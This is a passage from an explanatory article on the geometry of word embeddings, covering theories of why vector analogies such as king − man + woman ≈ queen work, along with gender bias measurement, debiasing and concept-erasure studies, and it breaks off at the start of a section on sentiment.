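"Water" is common near both "ice" and "steam", and "fashion" is rare near both, so both ratios are close to 1 and neither word helps much to distinguish ice from steam. "Solid" and "gas" do distinguish them. GloVe gets from ratios to vectors by using the fact that the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, as Stanford NLP explains on the project page.

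Now suppose that "she" is 8 times likelier near "queen" than near "king", and also 8 times likelier near "woman" than near "man". When we subtract one PMI value from another, the overall frequency of "she" cancels, as does the shift of log k. If the dot products match the table exactly, this leaves

*c*_she · (queen − king) = log 8 = 2.08

*c*_she · (woman − man) = log 8 = 2.08

and therefore

*c*_she · [ (queen − king) − (woman − man) ] = 0

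The expression in square brackets is the gap by which the parallelogram fails to close. If the ratios match for "she", the gap is perpendicular to the neighbour vector of "she", but it need not be zero. If they match for 300 neighbours with linearly independent vectors, the gap in a 300-dimensional space must be zero, so king − man + woman is exactly queen. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved this in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table perfectly. They also proved the converse, that a closed parallelogram requires matching ratios for every neighbour.

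Here are some invented ratios, including one that breaks the pattern.

| Neighbour | "queen" relative to "king" | "woman" relative to "man" | Difference of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| he | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| crown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| guitar | 6 | 1 | 1.79 |

"Guitar" occurs unusually often near "queen" because of the rock band, but not near "woman". The gap between "queen" and the point that the arithmetic predicts must therefore have a dot product of 1.79 with the neighbour vector of "guitar", so the gap cannot be zero.

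Scarce data can break the pattern too. If two words never occur together, their PMI is minus infinity, the logarithm of zero. If they occur together only a few times, one more sentence containing both can change the ratio a lot. In Wikipedia, common countries and their capitals occur together a median of 3,436.5 times, compared with 19 times for countries and their currencies. Ethayarajh and colleagues report 3CosAdd accuracies of 95.4% for capitals and 9.2% for currencies.

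The ratio argument explains parallel offsets by a pattern in text, but still leaves us to explain the pattern itself. For each of thousands of neighbouring words, the ratio of its frequency near "queen" to its frequency near "king" has to match the ratio for "woman" and "man", and we need a reason why it would.

### Random walks, equal sides and paraphrases

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, modelled text as the work of a writer whose topic drifts. The topic is a vector in the same space as the words, and it takes a slow random walk. At each step, the probability of writing a word is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the word's vector and the topic. Words a few places apart come from nearly the same topic, so words whose vectors point the same way tend to occur together. If the word vectors are also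 scattered evenly in all directions, the model gives

PMI(w, w′) ≈ *w* · *w*′ / d

where d is the number of dimensions. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's derivation, this works with far fewer dimensions than words. The even scatter also keeps small mismatches in the ratios from moving the answer far. But the model doesn't explain why the ratios match in the first place, and its main assumption fails in practice, since Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly scattered.

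Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid assumptions about how the vectors are scattered. They define a quantity called co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

"Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies" shows that the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their co-occurrence shifted PMI (csPMI) rises, where csPMI is the pair's PMI plus the log of its co-occurrence probability. If king–queen and man–woman have equal csPMI, their offsets are therefore equally long. The four words form a parallelogram if and only if both pairs of opposite sides have equal csPMI and all four points lie in one plane. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the PMI table without error, that every word has the same probability of appearing near itself, and that the neighbour vectors are a scaled copy of the target vectors.

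These conditions hold for every parallelogram, but they don't guarantee one. Take one offset from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and another from (1, 1) to (4, 0). The points share a plane, both offsets have length √10, and the other two sides both have length √2. Yet the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which aren't parallel. (The proof about ratios doesn't have this problem.)

The theory has some support from data. Across the 14 categories of the Google test set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. But rare pairs alone could produce much of this correlation, because their counts are noisier and their vectors less accurate.

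Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, based their account on paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if the text around it looks like the text around the whole set, as "king" might paraphrase "man" and "royal" together. The analogy requires {man, queen} to paraphrase {king, woman}. In other words, passages that contain both "man" and "queen" should have the same mix of other words as passages that contain both "king" and "woman". Writing PMI_queen for the whole list of PMI values of "queen", they derive

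PMI_queen = PMI_king − PMI_man + PMI_woman + paraphrase error + dependence errors

For a neighbour c, the paraphrase error is log [ P(c | man, queen) / P(c | king, woman) ]. The dependence errors arise when the two words in a set occur together more or less often than they would if they were independent, either overall or near a given neighbour.

This account assumes that the step from PMI values to word vectors approximately preserves addition, and that every small set of words has some chance of occurring together. It doesn't require the vectors to have any particular distribution. Under the second assumption, the equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones such as "king", "carrot", "Tuesday" and "swim", so it explains analogies only if its error terms are small when the words form an analogy.

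Fournier and Dunbar measured paraphrase errors in 2021, using a 100-million-character extract of Wikipedia and windows of five words. Only 16% of the word sets that the BATS analogies require, such as "king" and "woman", appeared together in any window. For the rest, the error is undefined. Yet word2vec vectors trained on windows of the same size did as well on BATS as expected.

For the sets that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar compared the correct paraphrase with about 100 million other pairs made from the 10,000 most frequent words. If paraphrase explained the analogies, {man, queen} would be among the best matches for {king, woman}. Instead, the correct pair's average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. The dependence errors were three to nine times as large as the paraphrase error. These estimates are noisy because there were so few passages to count, and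 a much larger corpus might give smaller errors. But word2vec learned only from the smaller corpus, so whatever made its analogies work must have been present there.

### Words as bundles of attributes

A more recent theory offers a reason why the ratios match. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is feminine or masculine and whether it is royal. Rumelhart and Abrahamson's cube of kinship terms uses the same idea with fewer dimensions. Each attribute is +1 or −1, so d attributes define 2^d possible words.

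The key assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, each attribute has two equally common values, and the rate at which two words occur together is the rate expected by chance multiplied by one factor per attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the words share the attribute's value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute's effect.

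If gender has a strength of 7/9, two feminine words get a factor of 16/9, while a feminine and a masculine word get 2/9. "She" is therefore 8 times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king". Royalty also affects how often "she" appears near these words, but it affects both equally, so it cancels in the ratio. The ratio for "woman" and "man" is also 8, because gender and royalty affect co-occurrence independently.

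Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁α₁(i)α₁(j) + γ₂α₂(i)α₂(j) + …

Here α₁(i) is the first attribute of word i, and γ is half the logarithm of (1 + s)/(1 − s), or 1.04 for gender. Apart from the constant, this is a dot product between word vectors with one coordinate per attribute, equal to +√γ or −√γ. Changing any word from masculine to feminine moves its vector by 2√1.04 = 2.04 along the gender coordinate and leaves the others unchanged, so the offsets are exactly parallel. All 2^d words fit in d + 1 dimensions, so the 256 words formed from eight attributes need only nine.

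Korchinski and colleagues set out to explain four earlier observations, the first two of which concern the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each word, and the table is a sum of these patterns weighted by their eigenvalues. Vectors with K numbers per word keep the K patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Researchers had found that the strongest patterns already separate words by meaning, and that analogy accuracy rises as the vectors keep more patterns and then levels off. In the model, the strongest patterns are one that gives every word the same number and one for each attribute. Accuracy based on PMI reaches 100% once the vectors include the patterns for all the attributes.

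The third observation is that analogies work better with PMI than with the plain ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence. With two attributes, the plain ratio is

(1 + s₁α₁β₁)(1 + s₂α₂β₂) = 1 + s₁α₁β₁ + s₂α₂β₂ + s₁s₂α₁α₂β₁β₂

where α and β are the attributes of the two words. The last term adds a coordinate proportional to gender times royalty. It is positive for "man" (−1 times −1) and "queen" (1 times 1), but negative for "woman" and "king". Going from "man" to "woman" therefore lowers this coordinate, while going from "king" to "queen" raises it, and the offsets are no longer parallel. Taking the logarithm removes the term. The problem is small when the attributes are weak, because s₁s₂ is then much smaller than s₁ or s₂.

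### Deleting the pairs from the text

The fourth observation is that word vectors still solve the analogies when trained on text in which no sentence contains both words of a related pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) concluded that co-occurrences of the related words are not the main reason the analogies work.

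The ratio argument helps explain this. The gender offset depends on how "queen" and "king" each occur with "she", "he", "actress" and thousands of other words, and most of those sentences remain after the deletion. In the attribute model with 256 words, the co-occurrence table has 65,536 cells. The 128 pairs that differ only in gender fill 256 of them, or 0.4%. As the number of attributes d grows, the patterns' weights grow in proportion to 2^d, while the disturbance from deleting the pairs grows only in proportion to the square root of 2^d.

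Korchinski and colleagues ran a similar test on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They set the PMI of a relation's own pairs to zero and made new vectors from the altered table. Analogy accuracy hardly fell, even when they did this for all the relations at once. But at high embedding dimensions, the deletion adds noisy patterns that eventually spoil the analogies.

This result is hard to explain with csPMI. The csPMI of "king" and "queen" depends directly on how often the two words occur together, so after the deletion it is minus infinity. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns vectors that reproduce the table perfectly. But the equality the theorem requires can't explain why the analogy works in compressed vectors trained on the edited text.

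The attribute model also produces accurate analogies when words are missing and the data are noisy. In a version with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, which removed over 97% of the table, and added noise to what remained. Analogies were still accurate with 12 or more dimensions. The missing words matter because most combinations of attributes have no word in a real language.

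Real words fit the model only roughly. Korchinski and colleagues give the examples of ambiguous words, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. The independence assumption is also doubtful for "king" and "queen", whose contexts differ in more than gender. The evidence from Wikipedia is accuracy on the Google test set, which partly measures how close the word vectors are to each other.

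Still, the model fits the differences between relations fairly well. A plural ending changes the grammar of any noun in much the same way, as if it flipped one attribute. No single attribute distinguishes both "player" from "team" and "tree" from "forest", so the model doesn't predict parallel offsets for this relation, and the BATS results show little sign of them.

### A shared signal with a lot of noise

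Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't establish which compressed version of the PMI table word2vec learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) show in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that the version matters a good deal for analogies. They compared vectors of 200 numbers for 10,000 words, all made from the same two billion words of Wikipedia.

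| Vectors | Accuracy on the Google test set (%) |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1 |
| SVD of a bounded version of PMI | 66.3 |
| SVD of positive PMI | 50.6 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4 |

The bounded version replaces log y with 2(y − 1)/(y + 1), where y is the ratio of actual to expected co-occurrence. The two functions are nearly equal when y is near 1 and still similar at y = 4, where the logarithm is 1.39 and the bounded value is 1.2. But for words that never occur together, the logarithm is minus infinity, while the bounded value is only −2. Ordinary PMI does badly under SVD because SVD mostly fits the enormous negative values of rare pairs.

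Karkada and colleagues derived the bounded table by simplifying word2vec's loss. They replaced the loss with its fourth-order approximation for short vectors, used the same vector for a word as target and as neighbour, and weighted all word pairs equally. Minimising the loss then means finding the vectors whose dot products are closest to the bounded table, and the table's strongest eigenvectors give the solution. Allen and Hospedales had objected to using one vector per word because it requires a table with no negative eigenvalues, and real PMI tables have some. For compressed vectors, only the retained eigenvalues need to be positive, and in practice they are.

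The simplified model also has an exact solution for the course of training. Starting from very small random vectors, it learns one pattern at a time, beginning with the strongest. On Wikipedia text, the first three patterns correspond to biography, government and geography. The derivation for random starting vectors drops some small terms, and Karkada and colleagues leave a fully rigorous version to future work. In their experiments, real word2vec training followed nearly the same course.

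Many patterns together represent a relation such as verb tense. The offset from "going" to "went" combines a handful of strong patterns, many of them related to history or change over time, with small contributions from many others. To separate what the offsets share from the rest, Karkada and colleagues stacked the offsets of about 30 word pairs from one relation into a matrix and examined its spectrum. The spectrum resembled that of random vectors, except for one large outlier, as expected if each offset were a shared vector plus random noise.

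This fits the modest parallelism that Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar measured. Without noise, the attribute model would give a cosine of 1 between offsets, but they found a mean of 0.295 for inflections. If the noise differs independently from pair to pair, that mean implies that the shared vector accounts for about 30% of an offset's squared length.

The ratio of signal to noise rises during training as the model learns the patterns that carry the relation, then falls as it learns patterns that mostly add noise. Accuracy doesn't always fall with it, because the words also move further apart. "Tokyo" can still be the nearest word to Japan − France + Paris even though it is now further from the computed point.

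### Months lie on a circle

Many concepts are a matter of degree or position, unlike the attributes in Korchinski's model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied months, historical years and places. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, a property they call translation symmetry. For example, January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

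The symmetry determines the eigenvectors. For months, which repeat in a cycle, each eigenvector is a sine or cosine wave around the year. The strongest pair completes one cycle per year, so its two values for each month place the 12 months on a circle in calendar order. Weaker eigenvectors have higher frequencies and add ripples. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve.

On a circle, the offset from one month to the next turns by 30 degrees each time. The January–February offset is perpendicular to April–May and exactly opposite to July–August. With January at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and July at (−1, 0), the analogy January : February :: July : ? leads to the point

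July − January + February = (−1.13, 0.5)

June is the month with the highest cosine similarity to this point. "Next month" is about as regular as a relation can be, and co-occurrence gives it a very orderly geometry, but the offsets from each month to the next don't share a direction in this plane.

A linear probe can still recover historical years, even though they lie on a curve, by combining several of the waves, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line. According to the theory, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of waves the probe uses. For places on a map, which need two coordinates, it shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

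Karkada and colleagues also removed all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words and made vectors of 1,000 numbers from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May" because it is also a common verb). The information comes from seasonal words, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

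### What the proofs cover

All the proofs described here concern word2vec, GloVe or simplified models that learn from counts of word pairs. None applies to transformers, which learn from whole passages. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to next-token prediction, the task used to train language models. However, its exact solutions for how training proceeds require a squared-error loss instead of the cross-entropy loss language models normally use.

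For transformers, the evidence that pair counts shape the geometry is empirical. Karkada and colleagues found that their predicted curves for months and years closely matched the internal vectors of large language models. They suggest that transformers learn simple pair statistics early in training and build on them later, and earlier studies of language models support this. Context also affects the geometry in a way that pair counts can't. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the month vectors became more circular from layer to layer, and Karkada and colleagues have no theory yet for how this happens.

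## Is there a gender direction in word vectors?

The attribute model gives gender a single coordinate, with one value for masculine words and the opposite value for feminine ones. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, who were worried about stereotypes, looked for a similar gender direction in real vectors so that they could remove it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), they reported that Google's released word2vec vectors complete man : computer programmer :: woman : ? with "homemaker".

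### From ten word pairs to one direction

The offset woman − man is an unreliable guide to gender because "man" can also mean people in general and appears in phrases like "oh man!" and "man the station". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

The researchers first tested each pair separately. American crowdworkers had suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear". For each of the 100 most popular suggestions, the researchers guessed the gender by checking which word of the pair was closer. Their guesses were 92% correct with "she" and "he", and 75% correct with "Mary" and "John". For words that the crowd considered stereotypical, such as "sewing" and "football", accuracy ranged from 75% to 91% across the ten pairs.

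The researchers then ran a principal component analysis on the ten offsets. It finds the length-one vector *g* that makes

Σ (*g* · o_i)²

as large as possible, where o_i is the offset of pair i, scaled to length one. Dividing this sum by the number of pairs gives the share of variance that *g* explains. The analysis subtracts the midpoint of each pair, but not the average offset, since that would remove the very thing the pairs share.

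The first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. By comparison, ten random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each component would explain roughly a tenth of their variance. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes a similar result, with one important gender direction and further components that look much like random ones.

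The first component can be large even when the offsets are far from parallel. If every pair of the ten offsets has the same cosine *c*, the first component's share is (1 + 9*c*)/10. A share of 50% then requires a cosine of only 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees. Bolukbasi and colleagues say that the gender offsets are not parallel in practice.

The first principal component also may not represent gender, because squaring ignores whether an offset points forwards or backwards. In the earlier toy table, the gender offsets were (2, 0), (2, 4) and (2, −4). Their average lies exactly along the gender axis, but the first principal component is the other axis, with 53% of the variance. This is less likely with ten pairs in 300 dimensions, where the quirks of different pairs rarely line up. Still, the evidence that *g* is a gender direction has to come from how other words fall along it.

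### Scoring occupations

An occupation's gender score is the dot product of its vector with the gender direction. To rank occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues used she − he alone, because both words are common and have few other meanings. "Homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher" were at the male end.

Ten crowdworkers also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgements had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the scores. The scores from word2vec and from GloVe vectors trained on web pages had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the ordering isn't specific to one method or to Google's news articles.

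Most occupation words have only a small gender component. The average absolute cosine with *g* across 327 of them was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions. The order of the occupations is therefore better evidence of a gender direction than the size of their scores.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared word vectors with employment statistics instead of opinions. They scored a word *w* by its average cosine with a set A of female words minus its average cosine with a set B of male words:

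s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The female words were "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter", and the male words were their counterparts. If all vectors have length one, the score equals

s(w, A, B) = *w* · (average of A − average of B)

This is again a projection onto a direction, which runs from the average male word to the average female word.

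For 50 occupations, they divided this score by the standard deviation of the occupation word's cosines with all 16 gender words. In GloVe vectors, the result correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. For first names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly" and "Jamie", the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

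The occupations had to be single words, so the researchers shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped job titles they couldn't shorten, according to an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). When they repeated the scoring with word2vec, its occupation scores correlated with GloVe's at 0.88.

The 0.90 is strong evidence for linear readout because the direction came from 16 ordinary gender words and nobody fitted it to employment data. A trained probe could have learned the answer from labelled occupations. The result doesn't show that gender offsets are parallel, because the calculation uses only the averages of the two sets.

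### The association test and its weaknesses

Caliskan and colleagues used the same score in their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT takes two groups of target words, such as science words and arts words, and computes

effect size = (average s of group 1 − average s of group 2) / standard deviation of s over both groups

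The largest possible value is 2. A permutation test shuffles the target words between the groups to check how often chance would produce a difference this large.

| Groups compared | Associated with | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| Male and female names | Career and family words | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts words | Male and female words | 1.06 |
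| Science and arts words | Male and female words | 1.24 |

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) showed that the test can overstate associations. If each group has only one word, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two words' scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the gender words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The tests in the table used at least eight words per group, so their effect sizes aren't forced to these extremes. Still, the example shows that a single gender pair can't reliably rank nearly neutral words.

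Their other objection is that word frequency can distort the test. The length of a skip-gram vector depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a word vector of length 1 has a dot product of 2 with both a male and a female word vector, whose lengths are 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so the test finds a male association even though the dot products are equal. Common gender pairs such as "man" and "woman" have similar frequencies, so the problem is worse for other comparisons, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

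Ethayarajh and colleagues propose using the plain dot product of a word's vector with a length-one relation vector, without dividing by the word's length. They call this the relational inner product association. If the vectors reproduce the PMI table exactly and one pair (x, y) defines the relation, the score is a multiple of

log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ]

This is the same ratio used to explain parallel offsets. We can use it to compare a word's gender association in the training text with its association in the vectors. The table shows the results for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaged over the ten gender pairs. Negative numbers indicate a female association.

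| Word or group | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 164 gender-specific words, average size | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 random neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training strengthened the association for words that are gendered by definition or by stereotype, but not, on average, for neutral words. The text column depends on two constants that the researchers had to estimate, but a wrong scale would have affected all three groups alike, so it can't explain why the association grew in only two.

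Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to shared neighbours. Compression into a few hundred numbers pulls together words that occur in similar contexts, even if they seldom occur together. Counts of how often words occur together can even be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention gender when it is unexpected. Yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

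The ordering of occupations also appears in Arabic. Arabic nouns have grammatical gender, which could produce such scores without any stereotype. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* describes an attempt to separate the two. Grammatical gender affected the scores somewhat, but after the researchers adjusted for it, words for jobs such as nurse and secretary still leaned female, and those for doctor and lawyer leaned male.

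### Why "doctor" could not be the answer

Analogies are the best-known examples of gender bias in word vectors, but they are much weaker evidence than the projections. The exclusion rule bars the question's own words as answers, so 3CosAdd cannot return "doctor" for man : doctor :: woman : ?. Nissim and colleagues reran such questions on Google's vectors with those words allowed.

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
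|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

3CosMul gave the same answers. The usual rule excludes "doctor" as an answer, so a program would have to name some other word even if "doctor" had no gender component. The answer "gynecologist" also shows how vague the question is, since it may reflect the sex of the patients. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog", they got "veterinarian".

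But the answers in the right-hand column don't show that the vectors are free of bias. Without the rule, 3CosAdd usually returns the third word, as it does with "king". The answer would probably be "doctor" with or without a moderate stereotype, so neither version of the question is a good test of bias.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also generated analogies without choosing an occupation first. Their program searched for pairs x, y with the highest

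cos(she − he, x − y)

among words at most a distance of 1 apart. At least half of the ten crowdworkers rated 72 of the top 150 pairs as appropriate, such as queen–king and convent–monastery, and 29 as stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry. This removes one source of human choice, but x and y still can't be the same word, because the offset from a word to itself has no direction.

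The results also depend on the settings. Nissim and colleagues used this formula to find the best partner for "doctor" while varying the distance limit and the vocabulary size. With the original limit of 1, the best partner was "nurse" among the 25,000 most frequent words, "midwife" among 50,000 and "gynecologist" among 100,000. "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th by frequency, so the original cut-off of 50,000 narrowly excluded it.

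Researchers can also find bias because they are looking for it. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias in which the researchers accidentally ran their queries backwards but still found offensive analogies by picking from the list of top answers. The paper reported these analogies the wrong way round.

None of this affects the occupation scores, because projecting "nurse" onto she − he requires no search and excludes no words. The correlation of 0.90 with employment data uses every occupation on the list. Nissim and colleagues also stress that word vectors contain human biases.

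### Removing the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues removed gender from the vectors in two steps. The first, called neutralising, subtracts a word's component along *g* and scales the remainder back to length one:

*w* → (*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*‖

They applied neutralising to every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". Neutralising alone doesn't make "babysit" equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", because those two words also differ in ways unrelated to *g*. The second step, equalising, gives both words the same average vector outside the gender direction and equal and opposite components along it.

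In an invented example, the first of three coordinates represents gender, and the vectors are (0.28, 0.96, 0) for "babysit", (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "grandmother" and (−0.6, 0.48, 0.64) for "grandfather". Neutralising changes "babysit" to (0, 1, 0). Equalising changes "grandmother" to (0.70, 0.64, 0.32) and "grandfather" to (−0.70, 0.64, 0.32).

| Stage | Cosine of babysit with grandmother | Cosine of babysit with grandfather |
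|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| After neutralising | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| After equalising | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the real vectors, the share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 she–he analogies fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to he : doctor :: she : ? changed from "nurse" to "physician". Accuracy on the MSR questions stayed at 57.0%, so the procedure did little damage to the other relations the test covers.

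The debiasing method needs a list of words to leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions and trained a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the longer list contains "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but lacks "godfather". By their count, debiasing with this list preserved only 16.5% of the strongly gendered appropriate analogies, but 80.0% of the stereotyped ones. They built a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor–midwife, and neutralised a word only if its component was larger along that direction than along the ordinary gender direction. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones.

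### Gender groupings after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether removing the gender direction from word vectors also removed the gender information. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original he − she projection, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and clustered the debiased vectors into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 labelled words and tested it on 4,000 others.

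They ran both tests on a second set of vectors, called GN-GloVe. Its designers had changed GloVe's training to push gender into the last coordinate, which a user can delete. The table shows how often, in percent, the groups and predictions matched the original gender labels.

| Vectors | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, neutralised and equalised | 99.9 | 92.5 | 98.25 | 88.88 |
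| GN-GloVe | 100 | 85.6 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across a list of professions, the correlation between a profession's original gender score and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell from 0.747 before debiasing to 0.606 after. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, also found offensive associations in supposedly debiased vectors, using an algorithm that searches for biases without needing them specified in advance.

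These results show that one direction, estimated from a few pairs, doesn't hold all the information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. It is less clear what the remaining information is. Suppose that one coordinate represents gender and another represents care work, and that care jobs tend to have female scores. Deleting the gender coordinate leaves "nurse" and "nanny" close together because both are care jobs. A classifier can then predict the old gender score from the care-work coordinate, even if that coordinate contains nothing else about gender. Choosing the most strongly gendered words probably makes such overlaps more common than in the vocabulary as a whole.

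Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an explanation based on the mathematics of the projection. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair such as man and woman if it has the same PMI with both. They prove that subtracting a word's components along all the offsets of a list of pairs makes it unbiased with respect to those pairs, as if the model had learned from unbiased text. The proof makes the same idealising assumptions about the vectors as their parallelogram theorem, such as a perfect fit to the PMI table.

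Bolukbasi and colleagues, however, removed only the first principal component, not everything the ten offsets span. They also scaled the vectors to length one beforehand, which discards information the proof needs. The guarantee also covers only the listed pairs. If policewoman − policeman differs from woman − man, a word can be neutral for one pair and biased for the other.

### One direction or dozens?

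Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, named the assumption behind this work the linear subspace hypothesis. It holds that gender bias occupies a flat region of the vector space, with one or more dimensions. The number of dimensions researchers find depends heavily on their method.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used linear classifiers to find gender directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it used, and repeats with a new classifier on what is left. They used GloVe vectors and labelled 7,500 words as male and 7,500 as female by their projections onto the he − she direction. Before any removal, a linear classifier was 100% accurate, which is unsurprising because the labels came from a projection.

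| What they removed | Linear classifier's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| The offsets of the ten gender pairs | 80.7 |
| Ten learned directions | 54.4 |
| 35 rounds of learned directions | 49.3 |

The second row supports the warning about listed pairs. Removing all ten offsets, rather than only their first component, still left a good deal of information about gender that a linear classifier could use. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions contain it.

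That number depends on the method. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment but removed only one direction, the difference between the average female vector and the average male vector. This reduced a linear classifier to guessing, whereas the iterative method had needed 10 to 15 rounds. The classifier used in those rounds, a support vector machine, sets its boundary mainly by the words nearest to it, so removing its direction can leave a difference between the female and male averages. The later rounds also changed the vectors in ways unrelated to gender, and random projections had much the same effect.

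The single projection works because it makes the two averages coincide, which leaves the label uncorrelated with any coordinate or weighted sum of coordinates. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that removing one direction leaves nothing that helps linear regression predict the label. The same would be true if the labels marked words for food or were assigned at random, so the success of one projection is no evidence that gender has an especially simple representation.

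The direction between the averages also differs from the *g* computed from ten pairs. It includes every topic that differs between the male and female lists, such as sport or care work, along with any pure gender component. So a direction that removes all linear information about a label can be a mixture of several concepts.

Non-linear information survives even this projection. A small neural network still recovered the gender labels with 81.6% accuracy after Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the difference between the averages, and with 85.0% after the iterative method. According to *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Vargas and Cotterell's non-linear version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure worked no better than the linear one.

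## Is sentiment a direction in word vectors, and what did the "sentiment neuron" show?

English writers use "good" and "bad" in much the same sentences, whereas they use different pronouns for kings and queens. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". Only one word differs, so a program that learns from neighbouring words puts "hot" and "cold" close together. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) likewise explains that opposites are hard to tell from synonyms because writers can usually substitute one opposite for the other.

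Two word vectors can be close together and still lie on opposite sides of an axis. In these invented vectors, the first coordinate represents how often people use a word to judge things, and the second represents sentiment.

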